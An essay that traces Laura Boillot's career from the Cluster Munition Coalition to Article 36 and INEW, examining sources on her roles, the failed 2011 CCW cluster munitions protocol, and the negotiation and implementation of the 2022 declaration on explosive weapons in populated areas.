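# Laura Boillot: from the cluster munitions campaign to Article 36

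## Roles and dates: what the biographical notes establish

Laura Boillot is a Director of Article 36, a British non-profit organisation that works to reduce harm from weapons. She spoke for Article 36 at states' first talks on autonomous weapon systems, held at the United Nations in 2014 and 2015. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human action. Her background was in small arms, the international arms trade and cluster munitions. Cluster munitions scatter many small bombs over a wide area, and some of the bombs fail to explode and stay dangerous.

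Boillot's career matters to the debate on autonomous weapons because people who had won a ban on cluster munitions went on to press for limits on autonomous weapons, using the same methods. Boillot once directed the Cluster Munition Coalition (CMC), the international coalition that campaigned for the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions. Richard Moyes, also a Director at Article 36, co-chaired the CMC. According to Article 36, Moyes also coordinated Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that seeks a treaty on autonomous weapons, until 2024.

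### The approach, the organisation and the forum

The shared method is called humanitarian disarmament. It seeks limits on weapons because of the harm they do to people, not to balance the power of states. Docherty, Pytlak and colleagues (2023), in *Humanitarian Disarmament*, trace it to the campaign against antipersonnel landmines, which led to the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. Campaign groups, survivors, international organisations and sympathetic governments work closely together, inside or outside the United Nations, on new rules that restrict or forbid a weapon and require help for victims and the clearance of contaminated land. Treaties on cluster munitions (2008) and nuclear weapons (2017) followed the landmine ban. The method can also lead to a political declaration, a public commitment that does not legally bind the states that endorse it, such as the one adopted in 2022 on the bombing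 and shelling of towns and cities.

The organisation Article 36 dates from 2011. It is named after Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. In September 2025 its team page listed nine people, two of them consultants. They do research, draft policy and run or support coalitions. The organisation lists several governments among its past and present funders, including Norway's and Austria's, as well as the AI company DeepMind and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI.

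The talks of 2014 and 2015 took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 United Nations treaty whose members negotiate limits on particular weapons and decide by consensus, so one objecting state can stop a decision. By 2023 a majority of CCW members had voiced support for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, but Docherty and colleagues argued that some military powers had slowed the work, and they advised campaigners to look for another forum. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide for campaigners from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, blames Russia for using the consensus rule to block progress.

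The UN General Assembly can decide by vote. In December 2025 it voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, to adopt a resolution calling on CCW members to complete their discussions "with a view to future negotiations". Despite this strong support, the resolution left the talks in the CCW, where a single state can halt them.

### The posts and their dates

Most of what is public about Boillot's career as a whole comes from three short biographical notes. One is on Article 36's team page. Another, *Laura Boillot*, is a contributor's note on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The third, also titled *Laura Boillot*, is in the Forum on the Arms Trade's directory of experts. The ICRC and Forum notes are identical, so they count as one source, and presumably Boillot or Article 36 supplied the text to both.

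All three notes list the jobs in the same order, but none gives any years. The Org's *Laura Boillot*, a page in an online directory of company staff, gives years for her posts at Article 36. Article 22's *On Motherhood* is an undated interview on the site of a jewellery business that works with remnants of cluster bombs from Laos. The business has no connection with Article 36 beyond the similar name. The United Nations' *Launch of the 2026 Arms Trade Treaty Monitor report* (2026), a press conference listing, provides the most recent firm date.

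| Post | Date | Source | How firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programme Officer, Control Arms campaign and International Action Network on Small Arms (IANSA) | From about 2003; end unknown | Article 36, ICRC, Forum on the Arms Trade | Post firm; date an inference |
| Campaign Manager, CMC | At the CMC by 2008 | The same three notes; Article 22 for 2008 | Post firm; start and end unknown |
| Director, CMC | After the post of Campaign Manager | The same three notes | Post and order firm; years unknown |
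| Programme Manager, Article 36 | 2012 to 2023 | The Org | Weak: one source |
| Director, Article 36 | From 2023; still in post on 25 August 2026 | The Org for 2023; United Nations for 2026 | Start weak; 2026 firm |
| Coordinator, International Network on Explosive Weapons (INEW) | By about 2019, until 2025 or 2026 | Article 22, Article 36, ICRC, Forum on the Arms Trade | Post firm; both dates inferred |

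The starting date of about 2003 comes from the biographical note shared by the ICRC and the Forum, which credits Boillot with "20-years experience" of leading coalitions. The note refers to the negotiations on the 2022 declaration as finished, and the Forum had it online by May 2024, so the twenty years would have begun between 2002 and 2004. That fits with the Control Arms coalition, which began in 2003. But twenty is a round number, and a Programme Officer does not usually lead a coalition, so the year could easily be off by one or two.

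In the interview, Boillot says she "started off working on gun control and the international arms trade", a subject that had caught her interest while she was studying and volunteering. The site's introduction combines two jobs and places her work on small arms at the CMC. This is probably a mistake, because her own answer doesn't place that work there and the three notes put IANSA and Control Arms before the CMC.

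Boillot told Article 22 that the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons had 23 of the 50 ratifications it needed to enter into force, which suggests the interview took place in 2019. She was also looking forward to negotiations on heavy explosive weapons in towns and cities, which Ireland opened that year.

Asked about formative experiences, Boillot named the negotiations of the 2008 cluster munitions treaty, which she said had "a huge influence on me and the work I am involved in". She described the process as intense and fun, and said she had learnt a lot from it and from colleagues who had lived through armed violence. She also said she was motivated by a focus on improving people's lives and by ways of working that "break from traditional diplomatic processes". This closely matches the standard description of humanitarian disarmament, which she learned on the job. The interview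 also places her at the CMC during the 2008 talks, but doesn't establish which of her two posts she held then.

### Director and coordinator

The Org's dates for Boillot's roles at Article 36 need some caution. Its page omits her time as Director of the CMC, which all three notes include, and describes her as "the Director" of Article 36, which has two. But no other source contradicts the dates it gives, 2012 and 2023. If they are right, Boillot was a Programme Manager when she addressed the first UN meetings on autonomous weapons and became a Director about eight years later. The Org is also the only source for her degrees, a bachelor's in politics and psychology from Keele University and a master's in international politics and human rights from City University London.

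Company filings would normally settle a question like this, because Article 36 is a company limited by guarantee and British companies must report every change in their boards to Companies House, the official register. The register's *Company Overview for ARTICLE 36 (07755941)* has the filings from September 2016 to September 2025. In that period two people joined the board, both in January 2020, and five left, four of them on a single day in September 2016. Boillot is not among them, nor is she one of the four board members named on Article 36's website. If she had joined the board before September 2016, either she would still be on it or the register would show her resignation.

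So "Director" is almost certainly a staff title, and the register cannot show when Boillot held it. The company has filed annual accounts up to the end of 2024, but these are unlikely to help because a small company does not have to name its employees in them.

It is much easier to establish that Boillot still had the title in 2026. On 25 August 2026 she took part in a press conference to launch a report on how states carry out the Arms Trade Treaty, and the United Nations listed her as "Director, Article 36". She had also delivered Article 36's statement to a meeting of CCW members on 14 November 2024 and given a speech in Costa Rica a year later.

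Her role at INEW is less certain. Since 2011, this network of organisations has campaigned against harm from the use of bombs, shells, rockets and other explosive weapons in towns, cities and other populated areas. Boillot was its coordinator by the time of the interview, and according to the ICRC and Forum text, she "led the coalition through the negotiations" of the 2022 declaration. Article 36 still described her as coordinator in September 2025, as did the ICRC in July 2026.

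By then, though, someone else had probably taken over. In March 2025 Article 36, as the network's coordinating organisation, advertised for a *Global Campaign Lead* to run INEW. The post was full-time on a twelve-month contract, to start by August 2025 if possible, with responsibility for strategy, staff, fundraising and relations with governments. *Júlia Codina Sariols*, a Forum on the Arms Trade profile that lists publications up to November 2026, describes Codina Sariols as INEW's Global Lead, in charge of its advocacy and coordination.

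Neither page mentions Boillot or a handover. Most likely, she passed on the daily running of the network some time after spring 2025, and the older notes are out of date. Her speech in Costa Rica slightly supports this. *Ending the Normalisation of Civilian Harm from Explosive Weapons* (Boillot, 2025) refers to the network in the third person ("As INEW emphasises"), which is a little odd for its coordinator. She may also have kept some oversight of INEW from Article 36 after the new lead arrived.

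### Credit for joint work

Some of Boillot's work does not correspond to any job title. Article 36 credits her with a recent project to bring more states into the cluster munitions treaty, and with having "contributed substantially" to its work on autonomous weapons, nuclear weapons and safe schools. "Safe schools" refers to the Safe Schools Declaration of 2015, a political commitment to protect schools and universities from attack and military use. The interview partly supports the credit for nuclear weapons work, since Boillot called the 50 ratifications "our current focus". Her specific contributions on nuclear weapons and safe schools remain unknown.

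It is just as hard to tell how large a part autonomous weapons played in her work. The text that the ICRC and the Forum on the Arms Trade share does not mention them. The Forum lists thirteen of her publications from 2018 to 2022, nearly all on explosive weapons and none with autonomous weapons in its title. This suggests that her later work was mainly on other subjects, but the list starts three years after the UN meetings of 2014 and 2015, so it does not rule out a larger role for autonomous weapons at that time.

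Organisations write notes like these about their own people, or ask the people to write them, and neither has much reason to separate one colleague's contribution from another's. Article 36's team page is more specific about Moyes than about Boillot. Article 36 credits Moyes with a key role in both the nuclear ban treaty and the Safe Schools Declaration, and with promoting "meaningful human control", its term for the human judgement and control that it says must be present in every individual attack. Article 36 brought this idea to the debate on autonomous weapons, and the page has no comparable claim for Boillot. She may have done a good deal to develop the idea, or she may mainly have presented it.

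The organisation's own history is blurred in the same way. Article 36 says that it "and its staff" played a leading role in the 2008 cluster munitions treaty, but the treaty is three years older than Article 36, so the credit can only come from jobs that people such as Moyes and Boillot held earlier at the CMC and its member organisations. The claim that Boillot led INEW through the negotiations on explosive weapons is also unclear. INEW now has more than 50 member organisations, and "led" could mean anything from setting their common position to chairing their calls.

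## Cluster munitions: what the coalition's records show

In Article 36's *Global public outcry at US plans to allow use of cluster bombs*, a coalition release from November 2011, the CMC argues that cluster munitions cannot distinguish between civilians and soldiers during an attack, and that their unexploded bombs threaten people for decades afterwards.

Campaigners launched the CMC in The Hague in November 2003. After talks in the CCW failed, Norway opened a separate negotiation, the Oslo Process, in February 2007. Governments met in Lima, Vienna, Wellington and other capitals, then adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008. It became binding law on 1 August 2010. The treaty bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of cluster munitions (Cluster Munition Coalition, 2013). Members have eight years to destroy their stockpiles and ten to clear contaminated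 land, and they must help survivors.

Many of the main owners of cluster munitions stayed out of the treaty. In November 2008, weeks before it opened for signature, a group that included Russia, the United States, India, China, Israel, Pakistan and Finland sought a CCW agreement instead. According to Human Rights Watch (2008), their text would have allowed the use of all existing cluster munitions for up to 20 years. Twenty-five states rejected it in a joint statement, but the CCW went on negotiating. The coalition's leaders therefore had to win new members for the treaty, see that existing members carried it out, and stop a rival agreement with lower standards.

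### The name in the records

The coalition's records list Laura Cheeseman as Campaign Manager in February 2011 and as Director in June 2011 and September 2012. Boillot's biographies list the same two posts in the same order. No professional source appears to state that Cheeseman and Boillot are the same person, so that identification is an inference.

Thomas Nash ran the coalition as coordinator until 31 January 2011. A release of 27 November 2012, which the Cluster Munition Coalition (2013) later reprinted, names Sarah Blakemore as Director, and she still held the post a year later. By 2014 Boillot was speaking for Article 36. These dates make it very unlikely that a second Campaign Manager went on to become Director.

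If the match is right, the directorship began between late February and late June 2011 and ended in the autumn of 2012. The biographical notes give neither date, but the end date fits with The Org, which lists Boillot as joining Article 36 in 2012.

### February to June 2011

Nash had coordinated the CMC for seven years when he left. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *Campaigners grateful to outgoing CMC coordinator* (2011) describes him as the public face of the campaign for many people, and says he planned to work on explosive weapons in populated areas. By November he was a Director of Article 36. On 1 January the coalition had come under the same management as the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, although the two campaigns stayed distinct.

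The coalition was still recruiting a director on 7 February. Two weeks later, a group of government experts met in Geneva to discuss the CCW's draft protocol (an additional agreement under the main treaty). Cheeseman spoke for the coalition as Campaign Manager and asked the CCW to end its discussions of cluster munitions by the end of the year (Cluster Munition Coalition, *CMC opening statement to CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, 2011). Cheeseman said the subject had been on the CCW's agenda for over ten years and the CCW was still "a great distance away" from producing a protocol.

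Cheeseman's main objection to the draft was that it banned only cluster munitions made before 1980, most of which would be past their expiry date. Two thirds of CCW members had also signed or ratified the 2008 treaty, which legally obliges its members to promote its standards. Cheeseman thought this would make it very hard for them to agree on a text that contradicted the treaty. In Cheeseman's view, countries that wanted to deal with the problem should join the treaty, and those not yet able to join should use their own national rules to end their use, production and transfer of the weapons.

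The speech is firm evidence of Cheeseman's office and of the coalition's official position on that date. It is much weaker evidence of who devised the strategy, and there are reasons to think that Cheeseman inherited most of it. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch, who chaired the CMC by 2011, had already argued in 2008 that a CCW text would lend "a sheen of legitimacy" to countries that wanted to keep using cluster munitions. The coalition had also addressed CCW members in November 2010, when Nash was still in charge. Cheeseman may have sharpened the argument or written the whole speech, but a statement made in an organisation's name is not enough to establish either. Boillot (2015), in *Weapons technologies that threaten us today*, spoke about how to organise such campaigns, which shows an interest in strategy but doesn't show who shaped the coalition's strategy.

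On 27 June Cheeseman spoke again in Geneva, now as Director, at a meeting on how members were carrying out the treaty. *Remarks by Laura Cheeseman, Director of the Cluster Munition Coalition* (Cheeseman, 2011) reports that 108 countries had joined, including those that had signed but not yet ratified, and that 57 of them had become full parties by ratifying. In February the figures had been 108 and 51, so all the growth in those four months came from signatories ratifying. In the week of the meeting, Grenada became the first country to join without having signed earlier.

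Most of the June speech was about implementation. Members had agreed on a 66-point action plan the previous November, and Cheeseman wanted them to report against it. The actions included identifying contaminated land, putting someone in charge of help for victims and, within a year of the treaty taking effect, drawing up a plan for destroying stockpiles. Two countries had finished clearing their land and eight parties had destroyed their stockpiles.

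Libya and Thailand had both used cluster munitions that year. Cheeseman argued that the heavy media coverage showed the stigma attached to the weapon. News coverage alone is weak evidence of stigma, since a war in Libya would have been news anyway. A better example, from ICBL-CMC's *Annual Report 2011*, is that Thailand at first denied having used the weapons, even though it had not joined the treaty.

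### The American case and the coalition's reply

The CCW negotiations reached their decisive stage at a two-week conference in November. The United States was the main promoter of the draft protocol, and on 16 November Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, argued for it to journalists. The State Department published the transcript as *CCW Protocol on Cluster Munitions Would Have Immediate and Tangible Humanitarian Effect* (2011).

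Koh argued that countries outside the 2008 treaty held 85 to 90 percent of the world's cluster munitions and that many of them would never join. These countries did take part in the CCW, so it offered a way to regulate them. A ban on pre-1980 munitions would cover over 2 million American weapons containing more than 100 million small bombs, about a third of the US stockpile. Koh said this was more than the 2008 treaty had prohibited for all its members combined. The ban would also cover millions of Russian weapons and more than a third of Ukraine's stocks. The protocol would require countries to report on stocks, clear land and assist victims, and they could strengthen it over time. Koh saw the two agreements as complementary.

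Human Rights Watch, a member of the coalition, answered these points in a statement near the end of the conference. It said that most of the pre-1980 weapons were at or near the end of their shelf life, and that armed forces would have to withdraw them with or without a protocol. The draft set no timetable for destroying them. An estimated two thirds of the stocks held by countries outside the treaty would remain usable, and these were the newer weapons that armed forces were more likely to use.

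The statement also criticized the draft's exceptions. States could use cluster munitions indefinitely if fewer than 1 percent of the bombs failed to explode, or if the weapon had a single safeguard. They could keep using weapons with no safeguard for a long transition period. William Lietzau, the Defense Department official who joined Koh at the briefing, defended the delay as a sign that countries took the commitment seriously and needed time to change their operations. Human Rights Watch thought the draft would give the remaining weapons legal and political cover, and said that states had never before adopted a lower humanitarian standard after a higher one was in place.

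The two sides largely agreed on the numbers. A third of American stocks under a ban and two thirds of non-members' stocks still available are nearly the same estimate. They disagreed about whether states would have got rid of the old weapons anyway, and whether a weak agreement would undermine a strong one.

Koh's comparison with the 2008 treaty depends on whether one counts munitions or the small bombs inside them. By September 2012 the treaty's members had destroyed 750,000 cluster munitions containing over 85 million small bombs, more than 60 percent of the stockpiles they had declared. These figures imply a declared total of up to 1.25 million munitions, fewer than the 2 million American weapons, but about 140 million small bombs, more than the American figure. Counting small bombs seems more relevant, because they are what kill people.

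"Immediate" was also an overstatement, because a CCW protocol binds only the countries that ratify it, as the Arms Control Association notes. When a journalist asked whether any countries outside the 2008 treaty had promised to ratify, Koh did not name one, and he conceded that getting 67 votes in the US Senate would be a challenge.

In Article 36's *CCW Review Conference ends with rejection of US-backed proposal for Protocol*, Nash also replied that governments willing to accept restrictions on their weapons under a protocol could "go home and put them in place at a national level". This is a good answer for American weapons, but it does less to answer Koh's point about Russia, because a US policy would not bind Russia.

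### How the protocol failed

On 21 November Branislav Kapetanovic, a former deminer injured by a cluster munition, gave the chair of the negotiations a petition against the draft. Arms Control Association's *CCW Review Conference Fails to Reach Consensus on Weak Cluster Munitions Protocol* reports that it had over 587,000 signatures. Four days later more than 50 of the CCW's 114 parties spoke against the draft, and it failed for lack of consensus. The conference also agreed no mandate for further work on cluster munitions, so the coalition got what Cheeseman had asked for in February, about a month early. The consensus rule helped the campaigners here, though campaigners now blame it for holding up the talks on autonomous weapons.

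The Cluster Munition Coalition's *US led attempt to allow cluster bomb use is rejected* (2011) credits Norway, Austria and Mexico with leading the opposition, strongly supported by the coalition, the ICRC and several United Nations agencies. It quotes Amy Little, by then the Campaign Manager, and Grethe Ostern of Norwegian People's Aid, but not Cheeseman. As Director, Cheeseman presumably had a large part in the coalition's work that autumn, but her own contribution to the outcome is hard to identify.

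ICBL-CMC's annual report says that the CCW negotiations and the response to new use of the weapons left staff less time to recruit members. The coalition accepted this because it considered it crucial that the 2008 treaty remain the standard. Even so, fifteen signatories ratified the treaty in 2011 and three other countries joined, bringing the number of full parties to 67.

Cluster Munition Monitor (2013) acknowledged that, even after the protocol's defeat, none of the states that had sought a CCW agreement had joined the treaty. Koh's prediction had held up to that point, and no specific ban covered the newer weapons in those states' stockpiles.

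### The last record of the directorship

With the CCW dispute over, recruiting members took up more of the work. In slides for a meeting in April 2012, Cheeseman grouped the 41 countries that had signed but not ratified according to their progress towards ratification. Eight were close: Australia, Cameroon, Chad, Gambia, Peru, South Africa, Sweden and Switzerland. Going by the ratifications on the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Media* page, five of the eight had ratified by 10 October. This is better evidence that the coalition was well informed than that it was persuasive, since these countries were already the closest to ratifying.

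In September 2012 more than 120 governments and 150 campaigners met in Oslo for the treaty's third annual meeting. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *More countries plan to join lifesaving cluster bomb ban* (2012), a release from the end of that meeting, is the last dated record that names Cheeseman as Director. Thirty-one countries that had not signed the treaty attended, and Cheeseman called it "heartening" that such states supported the ban. Gabon, South Sudan, Sudan, Suriname and Tajikistan indicated that they might join soon, and at least South Sudan later did.

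The coalition also criticised governments that were on its side. It condemned Australia's new law on the treaty as inconsistent with the treaty itself, and called on Canada to revise a bill that it said would let Canadian forces assist in the use of cluster munitions. The coalition had advertised for a new Director on 9 July, so Cheeseman's departure was probably planned well before the Oslo meeting.

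### Membership since then

Boillot's recent project at Article 36 to widen the treaty's membership took up much the same task that Cheeseman described in 2011 and 2012. The number of parties does not measure the project's success, because the CMC, the ICRC, the United Nations and friendly governments also press countries to join.

The number of parties to the treaty has grown slowly, from 84 in November 2013 to 111 in August 2025, when Mines Action Canada (2025) published a CMC statement for the fifteenth anniversary of the treaty taking effect. *Vientiane Calling*, a report from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (Hessmann Dalaqua, Lankamer and Salama, 2026), lists 112 parties by February 2026 and another 12 countries that had signed but not ratified. Members have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared, nearly 1.5 million munitions and 179 million small bombs.

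In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to withdraw from the treaty, citing national security and rising tension in its region. According to the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Media* page for 2011, Lithuania had ratified the treaty in March of that year. This was between Nash's departure and Cheeseman's first recorded appearance as Director.

Countries outside the treaty have kept using cluster munitions. Russia has used them extensively in Ukraine, and Ukraine has used them too. Hessmann Dalaqua and colleagues report 314 civilians killed or injured across nine countries in 2024, 257 of them in attacks and 57 by bombs left behind. The true total is probably higher because reporting from war zones is patchy.

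The treaty's members met in Vientiane, Laos, in September 2026 for its third review conference. They have a new five-year action plan that goes further than earlier plans on environmental harm, according to CEOBS's *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (2026). Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026) quotes the head of Cambodia's mine clearance agency as saying that the conference condemned any use of cluster munitions by anyone. He also said that Thai forces had put 6 to 7 million small bombs on Cambodian territory. Cambodia is a party to the conflict with Thailand, so the figure needs caution, but a Thai military spokesperson confirmed in 2025 that Thailand had used cluster munitions. In 2011 Thailand had at first denied using them. If that denial was a sign of stigma, as the coalition believed,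 the 2025 admission suggests that the stigma has weakened.

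## Explosive weapons: what the negotiation statements show

The cluster munitions campaign asked states to give up one kind of weapon, whereas campaigners on explosive weapons objected to their use in populated areas. They could not ask states to give up explosive weapons altogether, because almost every army relies on artillery, mortars, rockets and aircraft bombs, and international humanitarian law (the law on conduct in war) does not forbid them. Their chief concern is weapons with wide area effects, which have a large blast, are inaccurate or land in large numbers. An unguided aircraft bomb can miss its target by hundreds of metres, and a multiple rocket launcher can hit a whole neighbourhood.

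### Why a declaration

The campaigners also settled for a political declaration instead of a treaty. A declaration doesn't need ratification, which Koh thought would be hard to get from the US Senate for a cluster munitions protocol. That makes it easier for states with active armed forces to accept. The United States stayed out of the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, but INEW's *States agree final text of political declaration* (2022) lists it among the supporters of the text on explosive weapons, along with the United Kingdom. Boillot (2022), in *The political declaration on explosive weapons*, saw much of the declaration's value in its potential to keep states, armed forces and campaigners working together.

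Nobody can enforce a declaration, and progress is hard to measure. Members of the cluster munitions treaty had to destroy their stockpiles, which outsiders could count. A state that endorses a declaration about how it fights can reply that it already fights that way. *Protecting civilians in conflict* (Boillot, Gisel and colleagues, 2024), an article on the ICRC's blog, reports that some states were giving this reply by 2024. A treaty against heavy weapons in cities would have been stronger on paper, but many of the states with the most bombs would probably have stayed out, as they did with cluster munitions.

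### INEW before the talks

Eight organisations, including Human Rights Watch, Oxfam, Save the Children and Action on Armed Violence, founded INEW in Geneva on 29 March 2011. Article 36 was not a founder but now sits on the steering committee. The first coordinators were Thomas Nash, who had left the CMC two months earlier, and Richard Moyes. Both worked part-time (Article 36's *International Network on Explosive Weapons (INEW) announced*). In June they presented the network's demands at a side event to the Geneva meeting on cluster munitions where Cheeseman spoke as Director (INEW's *International Network on Explosive Weapons presents a new call*).

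Boillot reportedly joined Article 36 in 2012 and was coordinator by about 2019. She probably took over between those years, but no source gives the date.

INEW's founding demands are useful for judging Boillot's later statements. The network called on states to acknowledge the harm, strengthen their policies, gather data, work for the rights of victims and develop stronger international standards. It wanted those standards to include a commitment never to use explosive weapons with wide area effects in populated areas.

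### What INEW asked for in 2019

Ireland opened the negotiations in Geneva on 18 November 2019. Speaking for the network, Boillot said that explosive weapons had killed or injured over 16,000 civilians in at least 56 countries that year (INEW, 2019). In populated areas, 90 percent of the casualties were civilians. The figures came from English-language media reports, and Boillot warned that they were "by no means the whole picture".

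Boillot called for policies "to stop or avoid" the use of weapons with wide area effects in populated areas, and described this as the centrepiece of a declaration. She also asked for help for victims, better data, access for humanitarian aid and regular meetings on progress. The 2011 demands had already covered policy, data and victims' rights, but not humanitarian access or regular meetings. The network's main request had softened slightly, from a commitment in 2011 that such weapons "will not be used" to "a presumption against" using them in 2019, which leaves room for exceptions. The change may have been a concession to armed forces, but the statement does not explain it.

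### From the first draft to the final text

Ireland circulated the *Draft Political Declaration on Strengthening the Protection of Civilians* (2020) four months later. The table compares INEW's requests with that draft and the final *Political Declaration on Strengthening the Protection of Civilians*.

| INEW's request, November 2019 | First draft, March 2020 | Final text, 2022 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
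| Policies to stop or avoid using weapons with wide area effects in populated areas | Restrict such weapons when their effects extend beyond the immediate area of the target | Restrict or refrain from using explosive weapons, "as appropriate", when civilian harm may be expected | Weakened |
| Prevent and reduce indirect harm, such as the loss of essential services | Make every effort to consider foreseeable indirect effects, and take steps to limit the risk | Take foreseeable indirect effects into account, and assess damage where feasible | Partly met |
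| Data on victims by sex, age and ability, and on the weapon types used | Collect data on direct and indirect harm, and share it where appropriate | Collect, share and publish such data "where feasible and appropriate" | Partly met |
| Assistance for victims and affected communities, and support for victims' rights | Make every effort to assist victims, families and communities | Provide, facilitate or support assistance to victims, families and communities | Largely met |
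| Regular meetings on progress | Meet periodically | Meet regularly | Met |

INEW had the least success with the request that mattered most to it. The commitments no longer included the phrase "wide area effects", which described the weapons an army should keep out of cities. The *Draft Political Declaration on Strengthening the Protection of Civilians* (March 2022) had already dropped the phrase from its opening description of the harm. Boillot attributed the omission to "significant push-back from militarily active states".

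The final wording is stronger than the first draft in some respects. It covers all explosive weapons, and it adds the option of refraining from use, where the first draft mentioned only restriction. The preamble also notes that the risk to civilians depends on a weapon's explosive power, its accuracy and the number of munitions. Boillot reasonably read this as describing wide area effects without using the term. But the text says "restricting or refraining, as appropriate", which lets each government decide when to hold back. Boillot's article says that the declaration requires states to "restrict and refrain", which is what INEW wanted the commitment to mean.

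The final text describes the problem of damaged services more fully than the first draft. It explains that energy, water, health care and education depend on one another, so damage to one can harm people far from the explosion. But the commitment itself is weaker, because armed forces no longer have to take steps to limit the foreseeable risk, only to take it into account. The commitment on data now includes a promise to publish it, but omits the mention of weapon types that INEW had asked for.

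Help for victims is the clearest success among the substantive demands. The final text counts the injured, survivors and the families of people killed or injured as victims, and it extends help to affected communities. It is hard to say how much of this was INEW's doing, because the commitment was in the first draft and help for victims had long been a standard part of humanitarian disarmament treaties.

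### The military objections

According to Explosive Weapons Monitor's *United Kingdom*, early in the talks the United Kingdom wanted the declaration to stress that existing humanitarian law was a sufficient framework. On this view, the problem is that some armies break the law, and the remedy is better compliance. The final text partly supports this position. It calls existing law "the legal framework" for armed conflict and says there is "no general prohibition against the use of explosive weapons".

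INEW replied in 2019 that many civilians die in attacks on military targets by forces that claim to comply fully with the law. This shows that claims of compliance do not prevent the harm, but a government could answer that many such claims are false. Boillot and her co-authors gave a better reply in 2024. They accepted that the law does not expressly prohibit heavy explosive weapons in populated areas, but argued that in practice such weapons are so likely to have indiscriminate effects there that using them lawfully is very difficult. They also argued that the declaration could close gaps left by "overly flexible interpretations" of the law.

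Militaries also object that stricter limits would help opponents who hide among civilians, because an army that ruled out heavy weapons in cities would give its enemy a reason to fight from cities. Every published version from 2020 onwards addressed this concern by criticising tactics that exploit the closeness of civilians to military targets, and the final text condemns them outright. INEW's 2019 statement does not answer the objection. INEW's best answer is probably that its demand covered only weapons with wide area effects, so an army could still attack with smaller or more accurate ones. This answer works better for rich armed forces than for those with few guided weapons.

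### Agreement in Dublin

Ireland chaired the talks for two and a half years. It held consultations in April 2022 and issued its last revision of the text on 25 May (Article 36, *Adoption of explosive weapons declaration to mark major milestone*). States agreed the final text in Geneva on 17 June (Varella 2022, *States agree to final text of political declaration*).

On 18 November 2022, exactly three years after Boillot's opening statement, 83 countries adopted the declaration in Dublin, according to the Government of Ireland's *Protecting Civilians in Urban Warfare*. The total had reached 86 by April 2024, and INEW's *Resources* page records the 88th country in January 2025. The network's news headlines up to September 2026 mention no others, so the total is probably still close to 88.

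### Boillot's part in the talks

The 2019 statement shows that Boillot spoke for the network when negotiations began, but not that she devised its position. The core of that position dated from 2011, when Nash and Moyes were the coordinators. Article 36 also credits Moyes with promoting "explosive weapons in populated areas" as a way of framing the issue.

Boillot was not the only person who spoke for the organisations she worked with. Simon Bagshaw, a former United Nations official, delivered Article 36's statement at the final meeting in June 2022. He thanked Ireland for leading the process and singled out Austria among the states that had prepared the way (Article 36, 2022).

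No diplomat, scholar or other organisation appears to have independently confirmed the ICRC note's claim that Boillot led the coalition through the negotiations. The claim is still quite likely to be true in the sense that she ran the coalition's work, since that is a coordinator's job and she held the post before and after the talks. Her role does not show how much she influenced the text. Evidence of that would be in INEW's internal papers or in the memories of the Irish diplomats who drafted it.

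### Putting the declaration into practice

At the signing in Dublin, Simon Coveney, then Ireland's foreign minister, said the declaration "will change how militaries operate in populated areas" (INEW's *The Political Declaration on Explosive Weapons*). Seventeen months later Boillot and five co-authors wrote on the ICRC's blog that, to their knowledge, "little to nothing has changed" in military practice. They wanted each state to review its policies, find the gaps, report the results and set a timetable for changes. Small first steps, such as translating the declaration, would also help.

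Their article was published on 22 April 2024, the week of the first follow-up conference, which was held in Oslo. According to the Explosive Weapons Monitor, almost 90 states and about 50 civil society organisations attended.

Before the second conference, held in San José, Costa Rica, in November 2025, Boillot (2025) assessed how states were carrying out the declaration. According to INEW's summary, most endorsing states had taken initial steps, such as naming a responsible official or starting an internal review, but specific changes to military practice remained limited. Boillot had campaigned for the declaration, and Ireland, Austria and Norway, which all support it, helped to pay for the assessment. These ties might have led her to overstate progress, so her finding of limited change is fairly credible. However, campaigners also have an interest in saying that much remains to be done.

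Other guidance appeared at the same time. Boillot (2025), in *Operationalising the EWIPA Political Declaration*, presented a toolkit that Article 36 and Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, had produced for armed forces. Human Rights Watch (2025), in *Protect Civilians from Explosive Weapons*, announced seven principles it had developed with Harvard Law School's clinic for carrying out the commitments.

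At a civil society forum in San José on 18 November, Boillot (2025) warned of "a dangerous normalisation of attacks on civilians". She argued that fewer states now protest when civilians die, especially when an ally is responsible, and that once double standards become normal "there are effectively no standards at all". She linked this to countries leaving the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions.

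In the speech, Boillot also returned to the 2019 argument. She said that many states treat the declaration as a promise to obey existing law, when its purpose is to set clear limits on what their forces may do. She again asked them to refrain from using explosive weapons with wide area effects in populated areas. INEW had failed to get that phrase into the commitments and was now trying to get the same rule adopted through national policy.

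### The casualty figures

The Explosive Weapons Monitor, INEW's research project, several of whose staff work for Article 36, provides the main evidence on whether bombing and shelling are becoming less deadly for civilians. In June 2026 the Monitor reported that explosive weapons had killed more than 22,600 civilians in 2025 and caused harm in at least 65 countries, territories and maritime locations. Deaths were down 21 percent from about 28,600 in 2024. Humanity & Inclusion's *Explosive Weapons Killed More Than 22,600 Civilians in 2025, New Report Finds* (2026) attributes almost all of the fall to ceasefires in Gaza and Lebanon. Attacks with explosive weapons that affected schools, teachers or students rose by 64 percent, and those affecting humanitarian aid by 52 percent.

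According to Explosive Weapons Monitor's *Methodology*, the project takes its death counts mainly from ACLED, a database of political violence, and its counts of attacks on services from Insecurity Insight, which compiles media reports in five languages. Much of the material is unverified, and the true number of deaths is almost certainly higher than the count. The data do not separate populated areas from unpopulated ones, although the project thinks most incidents happened where people live.

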